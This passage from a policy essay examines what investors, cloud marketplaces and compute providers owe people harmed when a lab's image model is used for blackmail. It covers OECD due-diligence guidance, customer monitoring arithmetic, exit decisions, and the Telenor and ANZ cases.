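- 10 hours writing to the lab, meeting it and following up
- 10 hours deciding how to vote and recording why

That comes to 240 hours, about one-seventh of one person's working year. The manager asks the six questions and can accept public documents as evidence, as long as outsiders have tested at least some of the claims.

If credible reports appear that people are blackmailing women using images made with the lab's model, the manager should write to the lab within a month. If the manager has no proper answer after three months, it should join other investors and support a reasonable resolution. If the lab has still not acted by its next annual meeting, the manager should vote against the directors who oversee safety, and say why. At Anthropic this vote could not change the result, but the directors and the public would still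 learn what the manager thinks.

### A plan for a pension fund that invests through a venture fund

Suppose a pension fund invests $50 million in the venture fund that owns four percent of the lab. The pension fund may never meet the lab, so it puts its questions to the venture manager. It should ask who checks for harm to other people, how the lab answered the six questions, and how the manager's director voted when safety issues came before the board (as far as she is allowed to say).

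A written policy is poor evidence of what a venture manager does in practice. The pension fund should ask to see one assessment the manager has completed, with confidential details blacked out, and compare it with what journalists and researchers have reported about the same company. This might take 15 hours per manager before investing and five hours a year afterwards. With 40 venture managers, the yearly checks would take 200 hours.

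A pension fund has most of its leverage over a venture fund's manager before it invests, because venture funds usually tie up their investors' money for about ten years. Before signing, it can ask for a side letter, a separate agreement with one investor, that requires the manager to report serious incidents within, say, two weeks. If the manager later hides or ignores an incident, the pension fund can raise it with the fund's other investors and refuse to invest in the manager's next fund. It should tell the manager this at the start, since managers often begin raising their next fund within a few years.

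### A plan for the lead investor in a private round

An investor putting $10 billion into a $30 billion round can get evidence that nobody else can. It already pays lawyers and accountants to examine the lab for weeks. Another 400 hours spent on risks to other people would be enough to interview safety staff without their managers present, read the incident log, and have independent testers attack the lab's image filter. At $500 an hour, that would cost $200,000, or 0.002% of the investment.

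Public documents aren't enough for this investor. It should ask for records of the last few releases, including any that safety staff objected to, and find out who overruled them. It should also ask to speak to a reseller chosen by the investor, not the lab.

The investor should raise any problems before it pays. If 200 of the testers' 1,000 attempts succeed, it can make a working filter a condition of the deal, or hold back part of the money until a second test goes well. If the lab won't let testers in, the refusal should be reported in writing to whoever approves the investment. After the deal closes, the investor should ask for test results every six months, and if it has a director on the lab's board, that director can press for the filter.

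### Duty to clients, competition law and secrecy

Fund managers often object that they must act in their clients' financial interests and can't spend clients' money on strangers. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that helps investors put pressure on companies, answers that responsible AI is a material issue for investors. This is true of large scandals, which can bring lawsuits, bans and lost customers. The argument is weaker for the women in the blackmail case, whose suffering might never affect the lab's share price.

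These checks cost so little that they hardly conflict with anyone's returns. At $150 an hour, the index manager's 240 hours come to $36,000 a year across all its funds. A real conflict arises only when an investor demands something expensive or sells at a loss, and in those cases the OECD allows for the limits of the investor's mandate. A fund has more room to act if its clients have asked it to consider harm to others.

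Competition law limits what investors can do together, and the OECD repeats this warning almost every time it recommends cooperation. Two pension funds that both ask a lab to finish its filter are unlikely to have a problem. A group that owns shares in three rival labs might have one if it gets all three to delay their image models by a month, because customers could see the delay as an agreement to restrict supply. Investors should also take legal advice before they jointly threaten to stay out of a funding round. The safest course is for each investor to refer to the same public standard and make its own decisions about buying and voting.

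Confidentiality is a fair concern too. A lab shouldn't hand out customers' data or instructions for getting round its safeguards, and a publicly listed lab can't give one investor market-moving news in private. The OECD suggests non-disclosure agreements or sharing information through a trusted body. Investors can also ask for results instead of methods, since a blackmailer can't work out how a filter works from its 1% failure rate. But too broad an agreement would stop the investor from telling the women what it had asked for. The investor should settle in advance what it may publish, including at least its questions to the lab and whether the lab answered.

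### Too much "consider"

The OECD's box for investors is easy to comply with. It offers its items as "practical examples", tells investors to file resolutions "where necessary" and to "consider" voting against directors, and sets no minimum. A fund that signed a pledge and held one meeting with the lab could say it had followed the guidance.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, complains instead that the guidance fails to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment, though it still finds the guidance useful for applying the OECD's risk-based approach to AI. This omission probably hurts small investors most, since large ones can pay someone to work out the risks of an image model.

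One argument for the vagueness is that the same few pages have to serve both a venture firm with five partners and a sovereign fund with shares in 7,200 companies. A fixed list of tasks would be too much for the first or far too little for the second. The vagueness also matters less than it seems, because the duty to do due diligence comes from the Guidelines themselves. In 2013, the Norwegian office did not need a checklist to find that NBIM had no strategy for most human rights risks.

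Elsewhere, the OECD is firmer. It expects companies to demonstrate "a credible prioritisation process" and progress against targets with deadlines. An index manager could meet that expectation with its ranking of 3,000 companies, the lab's six answers and a dated note of what it did about any bad answers, but not with a signed pledge alone.

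## What checks can reasonably be expected of a cloud or distribution partner?

An investor can check the lab and leave the lab to check its customers, but a company that sells or hosts the model has to check the customers itself, because it signs their contracts and can close their accounts. In the blackmail case, that company is the reseller. Suppose from here on that the reseller is a larger one, a marketplace with 50,000 business customers that runs the lab's image model on its own machines, so it knows its customers' names and their requests. The blackmailer's company, registered three weeks earlier as a photo-editing business, applies for an account.

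### The application

The OECD asks companies to screen customers before accepting them, where feasible, and to match the screening to the risk. It also suggests that companies deploying AI systems consider restricting access to some capabilities and collecting "know-your-customer" information, which banks use to establish who a client is. A cloud marketplace could ask for a customer's registration number, owner's name and planned use, and check the owner against people whose accounts it has closed.

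These checks would not expose the blackmailer on his first visit, because he has a real company and will write that he restores wedding photographs. An identity check helps later, when it stops him from returning under a new company name and gives the police someone to look for.

A limit on new accounts helps more at the start. If a new customer can edit only 100 pictures of people a day, the blackmailer needs ten days to make 1,000 images, which gives the marketplace's software time to detect him. The limit might annoy a real wedding studio, so the marketplace should lift it after a phone call and a look at the studio's work.

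Microsoft has promised stronger human rights checks on national security contracts. That is a sensible place to start after Unit 8200, but the OECD's suggestion covers any customer whose use carries a serious risk. Somebody should look at a three-week-old photo business for a few minutes, though it doesn't need a review by lawyers.

### Which sales need a second look

The OECD suggests an escalation system that flags potentially high-risk sales without slowing down the rest. The company writes criteria, and staff investigate any flagged sale before approving it. A company that already screens customers for sanctions or export controls can build on the same process. The criteria can cover what the product does, what kind of organisation wants it and where that organisation will use it. An intelligence agency in a conflict zone would meet at least two of them, so a company using this system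 in 2021 would have investigated a sale to Unit 8200 before approving it.

The blackmailer is easier to miss. The OECD's examples of uses that leading frameworks treat as high-risk include hiring, policing, border control and weapons development, but not sexual images of real people. A marketplace that copied the list into its sales software would not flag him. The OECD says high-risk uses depend on context, so the marketplace should add the ways people misuse its own products, which are well known for image models.

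Sales staff also have to be willing to flag a customer. Microsoft has promised to improve its guidance for staff, but guidance won't help much if a salesperson loses a bonus by following it. The OECD suggests training sales staff and building responsible conduct into the performance incentives of sales teams and resellers.

In this case the application form asks whether the customer will edit pictures of real people, and the blackmailer says yes, as any photo business would. Because of that answer and the age of his company, an employee reviews his application. She finds no website and asks for one. He builds it that evening with stolen wedding pictures, and she approves the account. She has made a mistake, but few people would call it negligent.

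### What the contract is for

The OECD recommends that contracts with users and resellers include conditions on responsible conduct, for example as an acceptable use policy. The large cloud companies already publish such terms, so their written policies differ very little from what the OECD recommends.

A ban on illegal use lets the marketplace act quickly without breaking its own promises, provided that the contract also covers evidence, though it won't stop someone who is already planning a crime. The contract should let the marketplace ask what a customer is doing and get an answer within a few days, keep flagged requests while it investigates, and switch off one function without closing the whole account. If a smaller reseller buys from the marketplace, its contract should require it to identify the customer behind a suspicious request.

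### Fifty abusers among fifty thousand

Once an account is open, the marketplace relies mostly on software to monitor how the customer uses a system. Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish monitoring practices that go further than the OECD's guidance, which only tells companies to consider such monitoring. They depart from that guidance mainly by exempting some large customers, because the OECD wants scrutiny to depend on how severe and likely the harm is.

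Staff time is the main constraint on these checks. Suppose a marketplace has 50,000 customers, 50 of whom are abusive. Its filter catches 90% of the abusive customers, which is 45, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 49,950, which is 999. If a full review takes three hours, staff would need 3,132 hours, nearly two people's working year, to review all 1,044 flagged customers, and only about 4% of them would be abusive.

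The filter is reasonably accurate, but abusers are so rare that even a small error rate among honest customers produces far more false flags than correct ones. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of flags that are correct to only about 8%.

A second stage helps much more. An employee first spends ten minutes on each flag, checking information the filter ignored, such as the account's age, the stated business and earlier complaints. Suppose this quick check clears 899 of the 999 honest customers but mistakenly clears five of the 45 abusers. Only the remaining 140 customers get a full review.

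That approach still treats every kind of abuse alike. A risk-based version would send the most serious suspicions straight to full review. Suppose 200 of the flags concern sexual images of real people, and ten of those flagged customers are guilty. The other 844 flags go through the quick check, with the same error rates as before.

| | Full review of every flag | Quick check first | Quick check, except for image flags |
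|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers found | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| Image abusers found, out of 10 | 10 | about 9 | 10 |
| Honest customers fully reviewed | 999 | 100 | 271 |
| Share of full reviews that find abuse | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Staff hours | 3,132 | 594 | about 1,080 |

The risk-based version takes about 480 more hours than the plain quick check, or a quarter of one employee's year, and on average it catches one more image abuser. Whether that is worth the time depends on how many women that customer would have blackmailed, and most people would probably say it is. The same extra effort would be hard to justify for catching customers who send spam.

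All these numbers are invented, and the real error rates could be much worse, especially if abusers learn what the quick check looks for. In every version, the filter also misses five abusers before any employee sees them. The marketplace will find those mostly through complaints.

### A complaint from outside

The blackmailer is one of the five, because he spaces out his requests. Six weeks after he opened his account, one of the women writes to the marketplace. She has no account there and doesn't know his company's name, but she has one picture and the email address he used to threaten her.

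The OECD asks companies that deploy AI systems to let users and other affected people report problems and appeal a system's decisions. It also suggests that they write a response plan before launch, covering who is on the response team, what triggers it, and which decisions software can make alone. Microsoft's promised anonymous channel would help with the first recommendation if outsiders can use it. Amazon's practice of emailing account holders is a fair first step when a pattern is merely puzzling. Here, an email would prompt the blackmailer to start deleting things, so the marketplace should secure its records before contacting him.

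The marketplace then has to work out which account made the picture. The OECD recommends marking the origin of AI-made content, with watermarks for example, where technically feasible. But it says that tracing origins is extremely difficult at the scale of the internet and that people can easily manipulate the data attached to a file. Even a surviving watermark might show only which model made the picture, so the marketplace also needs a record linking the picture to a customer. If it deletes everything after 30 days, the longest that Google keeps prompts to some of the strongest models, it will have no record to check when a complaint arrives in the sixth week.

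One answer is for the marketplace to delete the images after 30 days but keep for a year the account number, the time and a short code calculated from each image. Nobody could rebuild an image from its code, but staff could match the code to a copy that a victim sends in, as long as the blackmailer hasn't changed the image too much.

The OECD sets no deadline for these steps. When a woman makes a credible report of blackmail, the marketplace could reasonably stop the account from editing images of people the same day, investigate within a week, and tell her what it did. It shouldn't require her to prove the crime before it acts.

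### After the incident

The OECD wants companies to look for risks that their earlier checks missed, use what they learn to improve those checks, and periodically reassess their business relationships. It also asks them to publish information about their responses to significant incidents and about attempts to get round safeguards. The marketplace would search for other accounts that space out their requests in the same way. It would also change its brief check of new businesses so that a website created the same evening no longer counts as evidence of trade.

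Microsoft's promised reviews of its national security work depend on someone noticing that circumstances have changed, and in Israel journalists noticed before Microsoft did. Reviewing the riskiest customers on a fixed schedule is safer. Yearly reviews of 30 such customers, for example, would take 90 hours a year at the marketplace's usual three hours each, though a large government contract would need far more.

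### Identity checks for rented computers

A pure compute provider can't follow most of this procedure because it never sees the requests, but it can find out who its customers are. The American government has shown far more interest in customers' identities than in their prompts, mainly because it wants to stop foreign hackers and rival states from renting American machines.

Two presidential orders, from 2021 and 2023, led the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) to propose a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the checks would also have covered foreign individuals who own at least 25% of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. Five partners with 20% each would have fallen below the ownership threshold, so only the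 control test could have covered them.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the proposal would have placed duties on cloud companies' foreign resellers as well as on the companies themselves. Providers would also have had to report certain transactions in which foreigners could train large AI models that someone might use for malicious cyber activity.

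Gilbert + Tobin's *Long arm US AI regulation reaches through cloud* reports that the Commerce Department believed many providers and resellers already collected the information it wanted, so it didn't think it was asking for much. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that several deficiencies would make the measures ineffective. That criticism has some force, since a determined attacker can use a borrowed identity or a provider in another country. But it applies less to ordinary criminals, who often make less effort.

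The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. When the department acted on rented computing in November 2026, it used export controls instead.

Under those controls, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent time on the same chip in another country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

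The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows the gap by regulating the chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Data centres must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect owners.

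The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier lab rents. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January.

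Congress has been slower to address the same gap. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licences for remote access itself, and the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It had not become law by 25 June, when the campaign group FDD Action (2026) endorsed it. A day later, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

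These measures wouldn't help the women. They concern foreign customers, and the November rule applies only to very large amounts of computing, while the blackmailer needed little more than an hour on one chip. A compute provider also learns nothing new by checking the identity of a well-known lab.

Identity checks on people who rent computing would matter more if the blackmailer stopped using marketplaces and ran a free image model without safeguards on a rented server. No lab or marketplace would then be watching him, and only the company renting him the server could know his name. Providers therefore have good reason to record who rents even small machines, whether or not a law requires it.

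### What Microsoft's outside reviewers looked at

Companies can also ask outsiders to assess whether their services harm people. The findings depend heavily on the questions asked and the sources used, as the two outside reviews of Microsoft's work for the Israeli defence ministry show. The first looked for evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, and the second checked the Guardian's reporting.

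Both relied on what Microsoft's staff knew or had written down. The published results don't settle how far the company was involved in the surveillance or whether it owes anyone compensation.

By the OECD's standard, the largest omission is consultation with the people affected. The OECD asks companies assessing their risks to consult people the system may harm or, where direct contact isn't possible, human rights defenders, trade unions and civil society groups. Palestinian lawyers could have told Microsoft how soldiers used recorded calls in arrests, and nobody at the company would have had to open a customer's file. Their accounts wouldn't have shown whose servers held the recordings, but the reviewers would have known what to look for in the contracts.

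These were also investigations of allegations, not human rights assessments done before a sale. In 2021, assessors could have asked whose calls the unit would store, under what law, and which Microsoft employees would be allowed to report a problem to headquarters. Readers of a commissioned assessment should check who chose its scope, whom the assessors spoke to, and whether the company published the full findings or only a summary.

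### Where checking does harm

Monitoring intrudes on honest customers. In the first version of the marketplace's procedure, employees might read the private requests of 999 of them a year. The quick check lowers that to 100 if it uses only account details and employees don't read any requests until the full review. Customers should know this before they sign, particularly law firms and hospitals, which have their own duties of confidentiality. For them, a reasonable substitute is automatic blocking plus a named person at the customer who must investigate warnings, as long as the marketplace can still step in when that person appears to be involved in the misuse.

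A marketplace that kept copies of 50,000 owners' passports would attract thieves, so it should check each identity document and record that it did so, without keeping a copy unless the law requires one.

Wrongly closing accounts can do serious damage too. If the filter closed accounts by itself, it would cut off 22 honest businesses for every abuser it stopped. One might be a charity for victims of image abuse, whose staff upload the kind of picture the filter is built to detect. The OECD suggests weighing a measure against the other risks it creates and the benefits of the system. In practice, the marketplace should first pause only the suspicious function, give a reason unless this would help a criminal, and have a person decide any appeal within a couple of days.

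Cost is a bigger problem for small providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade body of mostly small and medium-sized firms, objected to the 2024 proposal in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). If one compliance officer costs $80,000 a year, that is $1.60 for each of the marketplace's 50,000 customers but $200 each for a host with 400. The OECD encourages small firms to pool resources to cut such costs. Exempting small hosts completely would be a mistake because abusers would soon find out which ones never check.

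Some government customers forbid all monitoring. Where local law conflicts with international standards, the OECD advises companies to negotiate their commitments before deployment and to consider staying out if they can't respect human rights there. A cloud company can't expect an army to let it read classified requests, but it can ask for a written list of permitted uses, regular reports from an inspector independent of the unit using the system, and permission for its own cleared staff to speak to a cleared lawyer at headquarters. A democratic government with working courts might accept most of that. If a customer refuses every substitute, the company can expect to learn of any abuse only from the press, and it should leave out the functions that could do the most harm.

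### Neglect and excess

A cloud or distribution partner would be neglecting its responsibility if it:

- sold an image model to anyone with a bank card, without recording who owned the account
- let a customer skip monitoring only because the contract was large
- left a credible report from a victim unanswered for weeks, or reopened an account for an owner it had already banned
- renewed a high-risk government contract after detailed public allegations without asking the customer about them

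It would be excessive to demand that a partner:

- read every customer's requests, or close every account its software flags
- catch every abuser, when even a good filter misses one in ten
- trace a single image through a data centre that it only rents out
- run the same compliance department with five employees as with 50,000

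## When should a partner suspend the relationship or leave?

Once the marketplace identifies the blackmailer, it can close his account the same day, and nobody would expect it to try to reform him first. Breaking with the lab is a harder decision. The lab released its image model before finishing the filter, but many honest customers use the model, and the marketplace, the cloud company and the fund may each be able to get the filter finished, a chance they would lose by leaving.

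### The rule for leaving

The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort. A company may consider it when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, when it thinks they aren't feasible, or when the harm is severe enough. Before that point, the company can suspend the relationship while the other side fixes the problem, or continue it during that time. Continuing is often better if the company can show improvement or a realistic prospect of it.

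The rule that leaving is a last resort applies only to harm that a company is linked to but doesn't contribute to. A company that contributes to a harm has to stop its own part. If a long contract makes stopping difficult, the OECD asks for a plan showing how the company will get out of the activity.

A partner deciding whether to leave should weigh its influence over the lab, the severity of the harm, how crucial the relationship is to its business, and the damage that leaving would do to others. The third factor is easy to abuse, since a cloud company that earns billions from a lab will naturally think the relationship crucial. The commentary to the UN's Guiding Principles uses a stricter definition, under which a relationship is crucial if it provides something essential to the business for which no reasonable alternative exists. A reseller with only one model to sell might meet that definition,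 but a cloud company with dozens of labs in its catalogue probably wouldn't. The UN also says that the more severe the harm, the sooner a company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave.

The OECD admits that some AI suppliers may be "difficult or impossible to disengage from", because so few companies develop general-purpose models or make the chips. This fairly describes a cloud company's dependence on Nvidia. It is less convincing for a marketplace's dependence on any one model, since Amazon's customers managed without Claude Fable 5 for part of June 2026. It hardly applies to investors, because a fund can nearly always decline to put in more money.

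### What staying requires

A company that can't leave should report the situation internally, keep monitoring the other party, and revisit its decision when circumstances change. The OECD adds that it "may also be in the enterprise's interest" to explain publicly why it stayed, what it is doing to reduce the harm, and how it will monitor the relationship. That wording is too weak because it lets the company decide whether disclosure serves its interest, so a partner could stay and tell the women in the blackmail case nothing.

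The OECD sets no deadline, so a partner could justify staying for years by citing the next scheduled meeting. It can prevent this by setting a deadline and a measurable target at the start. Suppose outside testers get past the lab's image filter in 20% of attempts in March, and the lab promises to cut that to 5% by September. If the rate is 12% in September, the lab has missed its target but made progress, and a compute provider whose contract is about to expire could reasonably renew for six months instead of three years. If the rate is 19%, improvement no longer looks realistic, and the provider should refuse extra capacity or let the contract expire.

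### What each partner can withdraw

Leaving means something different for each kind of partner.

| Step | What the lab loses | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace suspends one customer | That customer's fees | The customer's staff and clients |
| A marketplace removes the model | One of its sales channels | Every business there that built on the model |
| A compute provider lets a contract expire | Capacity, from a date it has long known | Users, if the lab can't replace the capacity in time |
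| An investor refuses the next funding round | The money, unless someone else supplies it | Hardly anyone |
| A shareholder sells | Nothing directly | The seller's clients, if the shares later rise |

The partners with the most power over a lab can also do the most harm to its innocent users. Suppose 2,000 customers of a cloud marketplace use a lab's image model, 300 of them edit photographs of people, and ten of those are abusers. Removing the model would stop all ten, but 1,990 honest businesses would lose it too. Disabling only the editing of people would also stop the ten, but 290 honest businesses would lose that feature. Suspending the ten accounts would hurt almost nobody else, but the marketplace would have to identify them first.

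The marketplace should start by suspending the abusive accounts it can identify. If new abusers keep appearing, it should switch off the editing of people until the filter works. Removing the whole model would be justified if the lab refused to fix the filter, or if customers could easily get around the narrower block. Microsoft took a narrow approach when it disabled certain services for one Israeli military unit and kept the rest of the defence ministry's business.

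Under the OECD's general guidance on due diligence, a company should give sufficient notice before it leaves, which protects a wedding studio that needs time to find another tool. But six months' notice would also let a blackmailer keep using the model for six months. The partner can more easily meet both aims by shutting off the dangerous function immediately and giving notice for everything else. A compute provider that can't see individual functions has to ask the lab to do this.

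### What happens when a fund sells

When a fund sells listed shares, the buyer pays the fund, and the lab neither receives nor loses money. The new owner may never ask about the filter. The seller also gives up its vote and its right to attend the annual meeting, though these gave it little influence at Anthropic, where the founders and the trust decide most things. A sale can happen without anyone judging the company's conduct, as when UBS's index fund sold its Hikvision shares because the index had dropped them.

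Supporters of divestment reply that if enough investors refuse to own a company, its share price falls and raising money becomes more expensive. This is true in principle, but the effect is probably small. If investors with 2% of the money in the market refuse to hold a lab's shares, other investors have to hold about 2% more of them, and they need only a tiny extra return to do so.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated the effect of divestment on a company's cost of capital in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). They used three figures: the share of money held by investors who refuse to own certain companies, those companies' share of the market, and how closely their stock prices move with the rest of the market. At the levels of the time, the effect was too small to change companies' investment decisions. They also could not detect an effect in companies whose ethical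 rating had changed. They concluded that investors who want change should keep their shares and use their rights as shareholders.

Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied that alternative in *Active Ownership* (2015), using the records of a large asset manager that pressed 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. About 18% of its 2,152 separate efforts succeeded. In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares did about 2.3 percentage points better than expected on average, and about 7.1 points better where the manager got what it wanted. Where it failed, they performed about as expected.

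An 18% success rate is encouraging, but it may overstate the manager's influence. The manager itself recorded which efforts had succeeded, and some of the companies might have made the change without being asked. Investors may also choose the requests that are easiest to grant.

Neither study looked at frontier labs, and the finding about divestment applies least well to private funding rounds, where an investor's refusal can deprive the lab of money. Other investors usually make up the difference, but a lab that is short of money, as several may be after this autumn's fall in technology shares, has more reason to listen to an investor's concerns.

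A fund has more leverage over a company if it is willing to sell its shares, but it loses the chance to ask for changes if it sells at the first scandal. This is a reason to follow the OECD's sequence and try influence first, as long as the fund is willing to sell if that fails.

### Norway's fund and the cloud companies

Norway's sovereign wealth fund came close to having to decide whether to divest from companies that supply the labs. The fund's ethics council used to recommend which companies to exclude, and the central bank made the decision. In August 2025, the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar on the council's advice because the company's bulldozers were being used in Gaza. According to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025), the American government publicly expressed concern, and the council planned to look next at Amazon,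 Microsoft and Alphabet.

In November the Norwegian parliament suspended the rules on ethical exclusions while the government reviewed them. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the Caterpillar decision would become a template and force the sale of technology shares worth as much as $230 billion, about 11% of the fund. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, says in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the suspension "had no root in reality" because those shares were never at risk. The council had not yet examined the three companies, so nobody can now settle the argument.

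The Council on Ethics still assesses companies and, according to *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, intends to use the same threshold as when it recommended exclusions. But it no longer publishes the assessments, so the public doesn't know whether it has since warned the bank about a cloud company's customers.

In October 2026 a government committee proposed new ethics rules for Norway's Oil Fund. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian business school where one of the committee's members teaches, explains that the bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it if that failed, an order close to the OECD's. The council would assess the risk, and the bank would choose how to respond. The bank would still publish its exclusions and its reasons.

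Critics object to the bank also having to consider whether the fund could remain broad and global without a company, with no limit on how large the company may be, and how the company's home country might react. In *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, an opinion piece in a Norwegian engineering magazine, Schjerva (2026) says the proposals would make the technology giants "too big to exclude". Schjerva argues that threats of tariffs or visa bans could protect companies based in powerful countries, even if nobody carried the threats out.

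The OECD's factors include the damage a sale would do, and selling a ninth of a national pension fund could be expensive for Norwegians. But the OECD also counts severity, and a company's size doesn't make the harm it is involved in less severe. The bank could take both into account by keeping its shares in a very large company while voting against the directors and publicly explaining why, so that the size of a holding would at least not be an excuse for silence.

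The committee also proposes that the fund should not normally exclude a company for selling a generic product that a customer misuses. Frontier models are highly generic, so the fund would rarely exclude a lab over something like the blackmail. That seems right as a starting point, because the fund should press the lab first. The proposal fits the Unit 8200 case less well, because engineers reportedly adapted Microsoft's cloud for the unit, and a service adapted for one customer is no longer generic.

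*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the proposals go to public consultation before the government takes a position. The review drew most of its early criticism for a different proposal, to let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons.

### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

A shareholder can leave without affecting anyone's data, but a company that runs a service often can't. Telenor, a majority state-owned Norwegian telecoms company, had about 18 million mobile customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The junta pressed it to switch on equipment for intercepting calls and messages as they happened. Telenor refused and concluded that it had to leave. It considered handing back its licence or shutting down the network, but decided that selling the business would do the least harm. In July it announced a sale to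 M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

The sale would also hand over the customers' records. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained to the Norwegian NCP that month on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar, which feared that the junta would use the records to find its opponents. By November the junta seemed likely to approve the sale only if a local company took the majority. Shwe Byain Phyu, a company known for its close ties to the military, did so. The sale went through in March 2022, and the new owners got the records and the interception equipment.

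In mediation, both sides agreed that every option open to Telenor carried severe risks. The company's data centre was in an area under martial law, and it says that employees who deleted the records could have been executed. A sale also kept the network running for hospitals and banks. Staying endangered customers too, because Telenor complied with all the junta's requests for past customer data after the coup. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that these requests covered about 1,300 customers.

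In December 2025 the Norwegian NCP found that Telenor's due diligence had fallen short. It did not say that Telenor should have stayed. Its criticisms concerned the way the company left:

- Telenor always put its employees' safety first, without weighing it against the danger to customers in particular cases.
- It made no thorough new assessment when the junta demanded a local majority owner.
- Its contract did not require the buyer to have any human rights policies.
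- It had no exit plan before the coup.

Telenor (2025) disputes several of the conclusions and says that it acted under heavy pressure, on the information it had. It deserves some sympathy on the pressure, because the office had not seen the company's confidential risk assessments, and it is hard to judge from Oslo how much danger a manager should accept for her staff. The criticism of its planning is much stronger, because Telenor's own review found that it had paid little attention to how it might leave, and the authorities had been asking for interception for years. The office did not decide whether the Guidelines had strictly required an exit plan from the start, but it recommends that companies make one before entering such a market.

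An AI marketplace holds records at least as sensitive as a phone company's, since people tell chatbots things they would never say on the phone. If it left a country by selling its local business, the buyer could get customers' names and any stored prompts and images. A partner can reduce that danger long before it needs to leave by storing little data and keeping it outside countries where the authorities might seize it. A marketplace that deletes images after 30 days would have far less to hand over than one that keeps them for years.

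If the marketplace dropped the lab's model and deleted everything connected with it, the women would lose the evidence linking the pictures to the blackmailer's account. The marketplace should therefore keep those records until their case is over. Its contracts should also settle in advance who may take over the records, how much warning customers get, and what happens to open complaints.

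## Who owes a remedy, and can a backer be sued?

The marketplace's records may show who made the pictures, but the blackmailer has no money, so any compensation will have to come from the lab or one of its backers. Under the UN and OECD standards, a backer owes a remedy only if it contributed to the harm, and only for its share. A court asks whether the backer broke a law or sold a defective product, so a backer can owe the women something under the standards and still win in court.

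### What repair would mean for the women

The OECD expects even a company that is only linked to a harm to use its leverage to get the responsible company to provide a remedy. So if the lab contributed to the blackmail, the four-percent fund should press it to pay.

The aim is to put people back where they were before the harm. The OECD lists five forms of remedy, and each has a plain meaning in this case:

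- **Restitution:** getting the pictures taken down wherever possible
- **Compensation:** money for lost earnings, therapy and legal costs
- **Rehabilitation:** psychological care and legal help
- **Satisfaction:** an apology, or a public admission of what went wrong
- **Guarantees of non-repetition:** a finished filter, or withdrawal of the model

Full restitution is impossible because copies will survive somewhere. The marketplace could provide some other remedies within days, such as paying for a counsellor.

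Neither standard has a formula for dividing compensation among those responsible. Suppose the women's losses total $300,000, and everyone agrees that the blackmailer is responsible for half, the lab for 40% and the reseller for 10%. The lab would owe $120,000 and the reseller $30,000. The blackmailer can't pay, and neither standard requires a company to cover anyone else's share, so the women would still be $150,000 short.

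### The bank that paid Cambodian families

The clearest case of a financier paying for harm done by its client began with a 2011 loan to Phnom Penh Sugar, a company owned by a Cambodian senator. A Cambodian bank controlled by ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, lent the company $40 million, a figure reported by The Cambodia Daily. The company and a sister firm had used police and soldiers to drive more than 1,100 families off their farmland, according to *Cambodia*, an account by Inclusive Development International, an American non-profit that helped the families.

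ANZ had some warning. Its consultants' November 2010 report left out the land conflict, although local English-language newspapers had covered it all year. But the consultants recommended a detailed impact assessment and rated it highly urgent. ANZ went ahead with the loan without making sure that anyone carried out the assessment.

The non-profit obtained the consultants' work through a leak in January 2014. ANZ then urged the sugar company to deal with the harm, but it did not succeed. Within months the company repaid the loan early and the relationship ended. In Inclusive Development International's *ANZ bank issued rare rebuke by Australian oversight body*, a spokeswoman calls this a decision to "cut and run" that did not end the bank's responsibility. She is right under the standards, because a company that contributed to a harm still owes a remedy after it leaves.

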